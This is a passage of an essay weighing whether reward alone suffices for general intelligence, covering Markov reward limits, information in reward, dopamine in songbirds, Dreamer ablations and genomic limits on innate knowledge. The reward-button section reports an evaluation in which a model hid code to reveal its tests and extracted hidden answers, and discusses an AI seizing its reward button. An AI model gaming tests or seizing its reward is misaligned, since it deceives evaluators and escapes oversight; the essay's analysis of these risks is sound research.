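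The obstacle disappears if the state includes the drug the robot gave last, because the robot can then earn 1 whenever it gives the same drug again and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Value with reward 1 for each dose of A | Value with reward 1 for repeating the last dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AA | 10 | 9 |
| BB | 0 | 9 |
| AB | 5.26 | 0 |
| BA | 4.74 | 0 |

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers the reverse of this task, in which the mixed policies are the good ones. Markov rewards can't express that ranking either, but reward machines can, because they add a small memory of what has happened so far.

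Abel and colleagues tested how often a task can't be expressed as a reward. They generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked each set with an algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no such reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that the counterexamples aren't isolated cases. But a random set of policies doesn't look much like a problem that a person would want to solve, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often the difficulty arises in practice.

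There is also a simple way around the difficulty. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a Markov reward can make any single fixed policy optimal if the designer rewards each action that the policy would take. Someone who is content with drug A can reward drug A and ignore B. Skalse and Abate consider this insufficient, because a learner in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank its imperfect attempts correctly. Another drawback is that the designer must already know the solution.

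### When a goal reduces to a reward

Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which Sutton is right. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, or between lotteries over histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

1. Completeness: for any two options, the goal ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good.
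2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences of this kind always correspond to a utility u, a number whose expected value is higher for the preferred option. The reward for each new step can then simply be the change in utility:

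reward = u(history with the new step) − u(history without it).

The hypothesis therefore follows almost directly from these four conditions. But the reward may depend on the agent's entire history, and Bowling and colleagues accept that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

A Markov reward needs a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It requires that

u(first step, then future) = r(first step) + γ × u(future),

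where γ may differ from one first step to another but is never negative. Putting the same first step in front of two futures can therefore shrink the preference between them but not reverse it. The painkillers break this rule. After a morning dose of A, the better evening dose is A, and after a morning dose of B it is B.

Attitudes to risk cause the same trouble. Many people would prefer a sure 5 to a coin flip between 11 and 0, even though the flip is worth 5.5 on average. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards cannot in general express this kind of caution, at least with a discount of 0.5 or more. Silver and colleagues, however, list risk-averse utilities among the things a reward can represent. The two claims are compatible if the agent can remember what it has won. Suppose it keeps a running total, and its reward is the increase in the square root of that total. Starting from zero,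 the sure 5 is worth √5 ≈ 2.24 and the coin flip ½ × √11 ≈ 1.66, so the agent takes the sure 5. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, mention recent work in which a similar running total lets an agent pursue goals such as keeping a quantity within a range.

### Goals that memory does not rescue

A designer who cares about several things can usually score each one and add up the weighted scores. Skalse and Abate prove that, for Markov rewards, a weighted sum is the only way to combine several objectives into one. A Markov reward therefore can't express the goal of putting safety first and using speed only to break ties, or of making the worst score as good as possible. In practice, a very large weight on safety comes close to putting safety first.

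Limits on averages are harder to approximate. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route (10 parcels a day and 2 units of smog) or a slow one (4 parcels and no smog), and its average smog must not exceed 1 unit a day. The best plan is to take the fast route on a random half of the days, which delivers 7 parcels a day on average. Now suppose the reward is the number of parcels minus a penalty p for each unit of smog. The fast route scores 10 − 2p and the slow one 4. If p is below 3, the robot always goes fast, and if p is above 3, it always goes slow. At exactly 3, every mixture is equally good, including always going fast, which breaks the limit. Hamidi and Deacon make the same point about an animal that should forage half the time. They don't object to multiple drives as such, since a fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number. But a single reward always has a best policy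 that involves no randomness, and a goal with a limit on an average may not. If the limit applied to the smog actually produced over any two days, a robot with a memory could alternate between the routes, and a reward could express the goal.

Skalse and Abate also discuss tasks about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". If the designer knows the robot's house, this task is easy to turn into a reward, because they can list the places with no way back and punish the robot for entering them. But no single reward of the usual kind works in every house. Abel and colleagues similarly prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no one reward works in all of them. This matters more to the premise than the painkiller example does, because people pursue their goals in places that nobody has mapped for them. A person at the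 top of a cellar ladder predicts whether they could climb back up. An agent could do the same if its reward depended on its own model of the world, and Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms that handle some tasks of this kind. They also cite algorithms for risk and for multiple objectives, so RL in a wider sense may still be able to handle a task that no Markov reward expresses.

The remaining doubts concern the conditions of rational choice. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* whether goals always satisfy completeness. Happiness and justice may have no common measure, and perhaps a walk on the beach and breakfast don't either, but a reward has to put both on one scale. They also cite the Allais paradox against independence. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5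 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from each, so independence does not allow the preference to flip. Abel and his colleagues don't reject the hypothesis, but they ask researchers to know what they give up when they write down a reward and to stay open to other ways of describing goals.

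*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further, calling the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress and proposing to drop the reward function. But part of its argument is that nobody has a scalable way to break down a game as large as Zelda, even when the reward is perfectly formulated. This objection applies to the methods for maximising reward and leaves open whether a reward can state the problem.

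I would not put much weight on incomparable values or the Allais paradox in judging whether a learner can solve the problems people solve. Nobody needs a common scale for all values to cure a disease or build a bridge.

### Problems that nobody can score in time

In 1831 the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson reviewed a paper by Évariste Galois for the French Academy of Sciences and could not follow it. Galois died in a duel the next year, and Joseph Liouville published the work in 1846. Mathematicians and physicists now routinely use its central idea, the group.

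A goal like "find fruitful new concepts" can satisfy all the conditions above. A history in which someone invents the mathematical concept of a group is better than one in which nobody does, and a utility function could reflect that. But nobody could have computed that utility in 1831, and a learner can't learn from a reward that arrives fourteen years after their death.

Silver and colleagues suggest human feedback for fuzzy, "I'll know it when I see it" goals. This works if the judge recognises a good answer on sight, and Poisson did not. New concepts are harder to score than proofs. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but a definition is neither correct nor incorrect, and its worth depends on what others later do with it. An engineer could reward a program for definitions that lead to many theorems, but the program might then produce definitions that lead to many trivial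 theorems.

### The reward button

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task, and some people expect it to limit how capable RL systems can become. In an online exchange with Byrnes about Silver and Sutton's plans, a critic argued that AlphaZero became superhuman in games that offered no way to cheat. In research or programming, the critic said, a reward may instead produce papers that look good but are wrong, or code that passes its tests but doesn't work. Capability would then stall until someone solved reward hacking.

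Byrnes replied that a person could hold a reward button and press it only when sure they won't regret it later. For example, the owner gives an AI $100,000 and promises to press the button if the AI turns it into $1 billion. After withdrawing the money, the owner spends a year checking for lawbreaking and other misconduct before pressing. The owner doesn't have to understand how the AI did it, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. Waiting makes rewards much rarer, which is a serious drawback for a learner with one life, but Byrnes expects that any AI with human-level general intelligence will have to cope with rare rewards anyway.

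The critic replied that human grading is slow and expensive, which removes much of the benefit of automation, and that it may cap the AI at the level of an expert judge. The critic also argued that an AI that can earn a billion dollars can probably seize the button. Byrnes agreed about this danger and said that his scheme would work only until the AI was competent enough to do that.

The umbrella example answers the worry about expert judges well, because people can often judge a result by using it. It helps less when using the result doesn't show whether it is right. Byrnes himself made an exception for research on how to make AI safe, where he said the AI would learn to produce arguments that convince him, and people have often found wrong arguments on that subject convincing. A new mathematical concept poses a similar problem, since the owner of the reward button may never be sure whether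 to press it.

A recent evaluation shows how poorly a score can reflect the intended task. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

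The estimate was 11.3 hours when the detected cheating counted as failure, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40 hours. It was 71 hours when those attempts were left out, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust.

The top estimate is more than twenty times the bottom one, and the only difference is how the scorer treats cheating. If the same scorer had supplied a training reward and nobody had caught the cheating, the model would have earned full reward for stealing the answer. But the case doesn't support the claim that hacking must block capability first. Although the model cheated often, its estimate was still over eleven hours on the strictest count, and METR thought its real abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. So far, hacking seems to have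 made capability harder to measure without stopping its growth. Hacking could still limit capability on tasks where the cheating is too subtle for anyone to catch.

The premise therefore holds for many problems, but not all. If someone can tell a good result from a bad one while the learner is still running, and the learner remembers enough of its past, the problem can usually be stated as a reward. That covers most of what people do for a living. When the value of work becomes clear only after the learner's life is over, any reward has to be a stand-in for the real goal. Galois had no score for the real goal either, and must have relied on some sense of what was worth pursuing. This means a good enough stand-in is possible, but anyone who wants to build such a learner still has to explain where that sense would come from.

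## Whether reward can be the only training signal

The second premise is that a learner with a suitable reward for a problem needs no other training signal. The reward, a single stream of numbers, then has to shape the learner's sight, memory and language as well as its choices.

### How much information a reward carries

Information theory measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes. If a learner succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

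H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A reward that only marks success or failure gives the learner at most 1 bit of information per attempt, when the two outcomes are equally likely. If success is rare, nearly every result is the failure the learner expected, which provides little information.

| Success rate | Bits per result | Attempts needed for one bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
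| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 88 |

A person might receive ten million rewards in thirty years. If each reward meant only pass or fail, together they would carry at most 1.25 megabytes of information, less than many photographs on a phone. Graded rewards can carry more, but even a mark from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits.

Prediction supplies far more information than reward does. If a language model gave the next word a probability of one in eight, seeing that word conveys log₂ 8 = 3 bits. At that rate, a 400-word page conveys 1,200 bits, whereas a pass-or-fail mark for the page conveys at most one bit.

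The gap is wider for images. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer, an RL program that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an episode lasts up to 36,000 steps, and at each step the program receives an image made of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. Apart from tiny rewards for health, it can earn only 12 rewards per episode, one for each milestone on the way to a diamond. Even counting the exact timing of every reward, those 12 rewards carry at most 12 × log₂ 36,001 ≈ 182 bits, while one uncompressed image takes up about 98,000 bits.

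These figures overstate the advantage of prediction over reward, because most of the information in an image repeats the previous image or has nothing to do with diamonds, while every bit of reward is about the goal.

A learner can also get more out of a reward by doing more computation. AlphaZero, for example, had the rules of the game, so it could search ahead from every position and train its network towards the moves the search favoured. That gave it a target for each move. A learner without the rules of its world has to learn them before it can search ahead like this, and learning them from rewards is slow.

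### What a reward leaves out

A program that knows only four words has to complete "The cat sat on the …". It can learn by prediction, where it sees the right word, "mat", or by reward, where it guesses a word and gets 1 for "mat" and 0 for anything else. The table shows how each method changes the program's score for each word, before multiplying by the size of the learning step. The reward method is a policy gradient that compares each reward with the average reward, 0.2.

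| Word | Probability before | Change after seeing "mat" | Change after guessing "sofa" and getting 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mat | 0.2 | +0.8 | +0.04 |
| sofa | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.10 |
| roof | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.04 |
| moon | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.02 |

Training by prediction adjusts the probability of every word in the right direction. With reward alone, a failed guess shows only that "sofa" was wrong, so the program raises the probability of "roof" as much as that of "mat".

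If the program guesses "mat", the reward moves all four scores in the right direction. Averaged over all possible guesses, the changes are +0.16, −0.10, −0.04 and −0.02, a fifth of the changes from prediction, because the program gave the right word a probability of 0.2. So reward moves the scores in the right direction on average, but the changes are small when the learner rarely succeeds. With a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the average change is a thousandth of the change from seeing the answer, and it comes almost entirely from a few lucky guesses.

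The great advantage of reward is that nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. But a learner can find out much of what it needs to know about its surroundings by observing. When it drops a cup, for example, it sees what happens a moment later. A learner trained only on reward can't use what it sees to correct its predictions.

### A bird that needs two rewards

Even a frequent reward can be wrong for part of the learner. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes asks the reader to design the brain of a bird that must learn a song. The brain has a circuit that judges how good the song sounds, so the obvious rule is to give more reward for a better song. But the bird also has to divide its day between practising and looking for food, and under this rule a bird that sings badly gets little reward for practising, even though it needs more practice.

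Suppose a songbird's song quality ranges from 0 to 1, and an hour of foraging gives a reward of 0.4. If the reward for an hour of practice equals the song's quality, a beginner at 0.1 does better by foraging and never improves, while an expert at 0.9 practises all day. If the reward for practice is 1 minus the quality, the beginner practises and the expert forages, as they should, but the circuits that control the voice learn to sing as badly as possible because the same reward trains them.

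Byrnes considers some other single rewards. A reward for improvement fails if the bird improves slowly, because practice then brings almost no reward just when the bird needs to practice a lot. A reward for wanting to sing well would require genes that can identify this abstract thought in the brain, and he doubts that most birds can think it. His solution is to reward the two decisions separately. The circuits that control the voice get more reward for a better song, and the bird gets more reward for spending time on practice when its song is worse.

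In theory, a single reward could still work. If the bird were rewarded only for attracting a mate, practice would acquire a high value because it leads to good songs later, just as cell A in the corridor became worth 8.1 although it contained no food. But cell A gained its value only after the learner had found food. A young zebra finch practises for a couple of months while it is growing up, before it has ever courted, so the reward for attracting a mate comes too late to teach it to practise.

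### What dopamine signals

According to the standard theory, fast changes in dopamine carry the temporal-difference error, which is how much better or worse things turned out than the animal expected. For example, a thirsty monkey's dopamine neurons fire when it unexpectedly gets juice. In *Actor-critic reinforcement learning in the songbird*, Chen and Goldberg (2020) point out that a bird's dopamine neurons do the same when it unexpectedly hits the right note.

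Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues tested this in 2016. They recorded dopamine neurons in singing zebra finches and distorted what the birds heard of their own song. Dopamine activity fell after a distorted syllable and rose at the moment when an expected distortion did not come. The Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) describes a version in which the researchers distorted one syllable 50 percent of the time and another 20 percent. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the bird should expect 0.5 from the first syllable and 0.8 from the second, so a clean rendition exceeds the expectation by 0.5 or 0.2. The size of the response depended on how likely the distortion was, as the theory predicts.

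In the corridor, value moved back from the food towards the start, and more recent work fits this part of the theory too. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (2026) reports that as birds grow, their dopamine signal shifts in a similar way towards the beginning of the song's learned sequence. When the researchers suppressed this signal in adults, the song gradually deteriorated.

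This is good evidence for half of Byrnes's story, the rule that a better song brings more reward. Fee and Goldberg's *A hypothesis for basal ganglia-dependent reinforcement learning in the songbird* (2011) suggests how the rule might work. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, would bias the song towards variants that turned out well, and this bias would guide lasting changes in the cortex.

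The evidence is weaker for the other half, a signal that makes practice more rewarding when the song is bad. Byrnes cites Fee and Goldberg for it through his own post *Big picture of phasic dopamine*. He has since added a note that the post "has important errors", although he stands by the general picture and says his changes mostly concern where in the brain things happen. The distortion experiments measured how birds evaluate their singing, not how they decide when to practise.

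Young finches further complicate the premise, because nobody rewards them for singing well. A young male first memorises an adult male's song, often his father's, and *Dopamine for performance evaluation* describes how he then spends months learning to copy it. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) argues that such a learner must construct its own reward function, presumably by comparing what it hears with the song it is trying to copy. So one of the clearest cases of trial and error in nature depends on a memory the bird acquired by listening, before practice began.

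Dopamine also does more than signal errors. Berke (2018), in *What does dopamine mean?*, notes that it conveys how much a reward is worth working for and promotes movement, even through fast changes that researchers had usually attributed to learning. This leaves open how the receiving cells distinguish a signal to learn from a signal to move. An essay in the magazine Asterisk reports that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which feed different compartments of the fly's learning centre. It also reports that a male songbird's error signals are much weaker when he sings to a mate than when he practises alone.

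This evidence suggests that a brain uses several reward prediction errors to train different parts of itself, and can change or mute them to suit the occasion. That is compatible with the idea that brains learn from reward prediction errors. A fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst into one reward, but it could not give the parts of the brain that control voice and timing opposite rewards for the same song.

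### Habit and working memory

Even when people learn from a simple reward, they may not use an RL algorithm. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*, Collins (2025) analysed seven data sets from 594 people who had to learn which of three keys went with each picture in a set of two to six. Each picture appeared ten to fifteen times, and after each key press the screen showed whether the choice was correct.

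Every picture has two wrong keys. Someone who lowers a key's value after a failure should avoid the wrong key they have tried more often, so most of their mistakes should fall on the other one. People behaved this way when there were few pictures. But in four of the five datasets that went up to six pictures, their mistakes at six no longer seemed to depend on earlier failures. In two datasets, people even tended to repeat their earlier mistakes late in learning. None of the RL models Collins tried could reproduce this pattern.

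A combination of working memory and habit explained people's choices. Working memory stores the result of a choice at once, but it holds few items and forgets quickly. Habit slowly strengthens the link between a picture and whichever key the person pressed, whether or not the key was correct. Habit alone does no better than chance. But if memory leads someone to the right key seven times out of ten, they press that key more than any other, and habit strengthens it most. The person then keeps choosing correctly after the memory has faded, and it looks as if they had learned the value of each key.

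The same combination also fitted best in the one dataset with unreliable feedback, where the right key earned a positive response only 92 or 77 percent of the time. Tracking average rewards is more useful there because single results can be misleading.

Collins leaves open the possibility that human brains use RL. A model with all three processes fitted worse, but it could also reproduce the pattern of errors, so RL may play a part that this task doesn't reveal. She also mentions that results from tests given long after learning, when working memory can no longer help, fit the standard RL account. Brains may learn values through dopamine even if those values barely influence behaviour in short experiments.

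Her participants also knew a lot before their first reward. The instructions explained the whole structure of the task and, in most of the datasets, stated that the feedback was truthful and that the right keys would not change. The experiments were short and used a handful of pictures, so they provide little evidence about how someone learns a trade.

The participants solved an RL problem, and without feedback their working memory would have had no results to store. But they seem to have solved it with two processes that would each fail as an RL algorithm. So when a person's choices improve with reward, researchers can't conclude that reward prediction errors caused the improvement.

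### The frightened camper

Byrnes's second case is about perception. He imagines a man, Ned, whose brain follows one rule: when something really bad happens, change synapses throughout the brain to make it less likely in similar situations. On a camping trip, Ned wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The rule makes camping less appealing to him, which is what the designer wanted. But it also makes him less likely to open his eyes the next time he hears scuttling, and makes his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

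The AI researcher Abram Demski concludes that, in general, an agent needs an instrumental part, which learns to get reward, and an epistemic part, which must not learn from reward in this way. Otherwise the agent's beliefs drift towards whatever is pleasant. Byrnes argues that brains keep the two parts separate, and that low-level vision seems to learn only by prediction. The separation also has disadvantages. For example, Byrnes knows that a narrow footbridge over a ravine is safe, but his fear does not respond to this knowledge, so he turns back and misses the rest of the walk.

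How serious the problem is depends on the punishment. If the punishment is a spider's bite, a man who can't recognise spiders will get bitten more often, and further experience should teach him to recognise them again. If it is the fright his brain produces when he recognises a spider, failing to recognise spiders does prevent it. Wishful thinking is therefore a particular danger for animals, whose brains compute rewards partly from what they perceive. A program that gets its score from a video game can't raise the score by misreading the screen.

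Ned's visual system learns to avoid fright. If it learned to predict fright instead, it would become better at spotting spiders, because spiders frighten him. Many RL programs train their perception this way, using the errors in their reward and value predictions to adjust the parts that process images. This protects them from Ned's mistake and uses no signal except reward. But such a program isn't trained to detect anything that doesn't affect its predictions of reward, and when rewards are rare, it has few errors to learn from.

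### Taking prediction out of a machine

Dreamer lets us compare the two ways of training perception. Its world model turns each image into a compact code and predicts the next code from the current one and the chosen action. It also learns to reconstruct the image from the code and to predict the reward. Inside this model, a critic network learns to estimate the value of imagined situations, and an actor network learns which actions lead to good ones. Both networks take only the codes as input, so their performance depends on what the codes contain.

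Hafner and colleagues trained versions of Dreamer on 14 varied tasks, preventing either the reward and value predictions or the image reconstruction from shaping its internal representations. They found that Dreamer's performance depended mainly on reconstruction, which doesn't use reward.

*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) reports results from a similar test on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, in which each program takes a million steps. The score depends on how many kinds of achievement the program unlocks, and a first success at one counts for more than perfecting an old skill. The last row of the table shows *MuDreamer* (2024), another attempt to do without reconstruction.

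| What shapes the codes, besides Dreamer's usual internal losses | Crafter score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Reconstructing the image and predicting reward | 14.5 |
| Predicting reward only | 3.2 |
| Predicting features of the next image, and reward | 16.2 |
| Predicting features of the next image only | 12.7 |
| Predicting the action just taken, value and reward | 7.3 |

Without reconstruction or a replacement, the score fell by more than three quarters, to 3.2, a drop far larger than the variation between runs. The score recovered in a new version that learned to predict a compressed description of the next image, so the pixels themselves were not essential. The original Dreamer earned more total reward than this new version, 11.7 compared with 9.8, but the difference between the two versions' scores, 16.2 and 14.5, could easily be chance. Blocking the reward predictions from shaping the new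 version lowered its score by only about a fifth.

The test shows that Dreamer needs prediction, but other designs might not. Dreamer is built around a world model, and a program built for reward alone might use rewards better. MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero, is a strong program that relies mainly on reward and value predictions. Hafner and colleagues report that after the same number of frames in the Atari game Alien, MuZero scored 56,835 and Dreamer 10,977. In Private Eye, where rewards are much rarer, MuZero scored 100 and Dreamer 26,432. This is the pattern to expect if reward can train perception only when it is plentiful, though two games are weak evidence and the programs also differ in other ways.

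Prediction also has a weakness, because it treats all details alike. A program that reconstructs images has to reproduce even leaves and clouds that are irrelevant to its task. According to Hauri and Zenke, MuDreamer matched Dreamer on standard Atari and robot-control tests, and did better when the robot tasks had natural scenes in the background. It did much worse on Crafter, probably because a program's actions there reveal less about its surroundings.

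In all of these programs, reward still trained the networks that choose actions. The experiments removed it only from the training of perception. They support Demski and Byrnes's recommendation that a learner use prediction to learn what its world is like and reward to learn what to do in it.

### What an ability is for and what trains it

Defenders of the reward view can reply that an agent learns to predict the effects of its actions because doing so can bring it more reward. In their view, the results above therefore illustrate the hypothesis of Silver and colleagues.

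The reply is right that prediction serves reward, but the premise is about what trains the predictions. A translator may learn Portuguese to earn money, but an answer key corrects her verbs, sentence by sentence. If she had only her monthly income to learn from, she would hardly make progress. Similarly, Dreamer's model of the world serves reward, but the errors that improve it come mostly from images.

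Defenders could make the bolder claim that reward itself might train an agent to predict. An agent with a memory could discover that it gets more reward when it compares its expectations with what it sees and adjusts them. Prediction would then be a habit that reward had reinforced. This is possible in principle, but the agent would have to discover a good learning method from rewards before it could benefit from it. A single learner would have to do this while still learning slowly, without the many generations that evolution had.

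Calling every prediction error a negative reward would make the premise true only by definition, because any training signal would then count as reward. A learner that actually treated the error as a reward would also waste information. In the cat example, the program would see the word "mat" but use only the fact that its guess was wrong.

Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) also object to the reward view in *Agent-centric learning*. They argue that if an agent's knowledge develops only as far as it helps to earn reward, the agent may be badly prepared for tasks that nobody rewarded during training. An agent in Minecraft might perfect a wooden fortress for its forest and then find itself in a desert, where general knowledge of materials and building would have been more useful. Curiosity rewards, which an agent gets for finding novelty or learning something, help only in part, because they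 tie the agent to the details of its present surroundings. Zhou and colleagues propose rewarding the agent instead for keeping a varied store of knowledge that it can easily rearrange. But that is another reward, so their proposal leaves open whether reward can be the only signal. Defenders of the reward view can also answer that a varied enough world would reward general knowledge anyway.

The strict form of the premise, in which every change to the learner comes from reward, may hold for games with frequent rewards, but it looks wrong for brains and impractical for machines when rewards are rare. The looser form that Silver and colleagues allow, in which the learner also uses other signals, is consistent with all of these experiments, and Dreamer is an example of it.

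Ineffable Intelligence's backers can give up the strict claim that reward is the only training signal without weakening their case much, because a program can predict its own experience without any text or video made by people. But what engineers choose to have it predict matters a great deal. On Crafter, a program that predicted features of the next image scored more than twice as high as one that predicted the action it had just taken.

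## What a learner inherits before its first reward

The third premise is that the learner doesn't need to inherit anything specific to its problems. Silver and colleagues make an exception for the newborn gazelle that has to run from a lion, because it needs some knowledge before it has any experience to learn from.

"Reward Is Enough" argues that prior knowledge is limited because an agent has little room for it and useful knowledge is hard to build in. An early human might grow up in the Arctic or in Africa, and face polar bears or lions and build with ice or mud. Nobody could inherit the details of every life they might lead, so people have to learn most of them.

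### The newborn zebra

Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who trained the Pong program, believes that animals inherit far more than this. In a 2025 post, republished by MarketNews, he describes a baby zebra that runs and follows its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. If it started by twitching its muscles at random, as an RL program does, it would make little progress in that time. A rough calculation supports him. At ten new muscle commands a second, the foal gets 18,000 steps of practice in half an hour, whereas RL programs that start from random movements commonly need millions of steps before a simulated body walks well.

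Karpathy thinks that much of what people call learning is maturation, in which a nervous system develops on schedule, as teeth do. In the 1870s the naturalist Douglas Spalding kept young swallows in boxes too small for them to stretch their wings. When he released them at the age at which swallows normally fly, they flew almost at once, so they can't have learned to fly by practice. Karpathy considers the rest of learning closer to fine-tuning, the adjustment of a system that already works. He regards pretraining on human text as engineers' rough substitute for evolution's outer loop.

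The blogger ishankhire (2026), in *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy*, quotes a similar remark from Karpathy's interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Karpathy said that a single algorithm that learns everything from the internet would be incredible, but "that's certainly not what animals do, because animals have this outer loop of evolution". He also thinks that animals use RL mainly for things like motor skills and hardly at all for intelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, disagrees about people, saying that he predicts others and himself better if he assumes that reward shapes their thinking too.

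Sutton thinks infants learn mostly by trial and error, as his example of the child learning to say "Paris" suggests. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues from the history of AI that programs with built-in human knowledge do well at first but eventually lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. He therefore wants engineers to build in ways of discovering things rather than what people have already discovered.

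The zebra is good evidence that an animal can inherit the ability to run, but it doesn't show that a learner couldn't acquire it. Lions would soon eat a foal that took a year to walk, whereas human parents carry a child who takes about that long. A machine that can practise safely doesn't need to run on its first day. The zebra does weaken one common argument for the premise, which cites animals as proof of what reward can achieve from nothing, because those animals were born with abilities they had inherited.

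### What fits into a genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 0.78 gigabytes. (Mowshowitz's summary of the interview gives 3 gigabytes, which is roughly what you get if every letter takes a whole byte.) A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses and 10¹¹ neurons, and picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits.

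| | Gigabytes |
| --- | --- |
| The human genome | 0.78 |
| One bit for each synapse | 12,500 |
| The address of the receiving neuron for each synapse | 460,000 |

The genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one, and most of it has other functions anyway. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck and concluded that genes encode rules for wiring instead. For example, the one-line rule "connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of a million cells. Zador attributes most animal behaviour to inherited circuits rather than to learning, since spiders can hunt and colts can walk soon after birth. He also suspects that the bottleneck is useful, because it forces circuits to be simple, and simple circuits tend to cope better with new situations.

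Although 0.78 gigabytes is tiny for a brain, it could hold the plain text of about 1,500 novels, which leaves plenty of room for instructions about lions, faces and the rudiments of grammar. Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes gives a tighter limit for the abilities that only people have. The two differ by about 35 million single letters, or roughly 9 megabytes, plus some inserted and deleted stretches, and most of those differences probably have nothing to do with the brain. So the instructions people inherit specifically for language or mathematics can't be very long, unless they mostly reuse what chimpanzees also have. I find this a better argument for general learning than the count of synapses.

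Zador and his colleagues later tested how far the instructions for building a working circuit can be compressed. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), a small network stands in for the genome. It takes the labels of two neurons in a much larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the two networks so that the large one could perform a task, such as recognising images, as soon as the small one had generated its connections. They compressed several standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and the generated networks performed almost as well as fully trained ones before any further training. When the original task was harder, the compressed networks also learned new, related tasks more easily.

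This shows that a short description can contain a complicated skill, but it's less clear that evolution could find the description. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) objects that experiments of this kind pass learned connections directly from one generation to the next. Genes mostly can't do that. For example, a bird's chicks don't inherit what it learned about berries. The paper models evolution with a genetic algorithm and learning with a separate process, gradient descent, and reports that evolved networks still learn faster.

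### Twenty genes and one good combination

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, built a simple model of how evolution and learning can help each other. An organism has 20 possible connections in its brain and gains nothing from them unless all 20 are right. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Each connection has a gene that comes in three forms. Two of them fix the connection on or off for life, whether or not that setting is right, and the third leaves it to learning.

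The population has 1,000 organisms, and each gets 1,000 learning trials. In each trial, an organism sets its learnable connections at random, and it stops if it finds the good combination. An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. One that succeeds has a fitness of 1 + 19 × (trials left)/1,000, so success on the 500th trial gives a fitness of 10.5, and a perfect set of genes gives 20. Fitter organisms become parents more often, and each child gets a mixture of its parents' genes.

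Suppose first that every gene leaves its connection to be set by learning. Each organism then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the combination in its lifetime. In a population of 1,000, about one organism succeeds in each generation, but its children have the same genes as everyone else's and must search from the beginning. The population would therefore be no better at finding the combination after a million generations.

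Selection without learning does no better, and Hinton and Nowlan never saw it solve the problem alone. If each connection is randomly set on or off from birth, a perfect organism appears about once in 1,000 generations. That organism must then mate. If its mate differs from it in ten genes and each gene is equally likely to come from either parent, a child has all 20 right with a probability of (½)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

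In their combined version, about half of the genes start out learnable, a quarter are set correctly, and a quarter are set incorrectly. A single incorrect gene makes success impossible, and the chance of having none is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, so only about three organisms in the first generation can succeed. A typical one of these has 7 genes set correctly and 13 left to learning. It has 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations to search and finds the right one within its lifetime about one time in nine.

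| Genes left to learning, with the rest fixed right | Combinations | Chance of success in one life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
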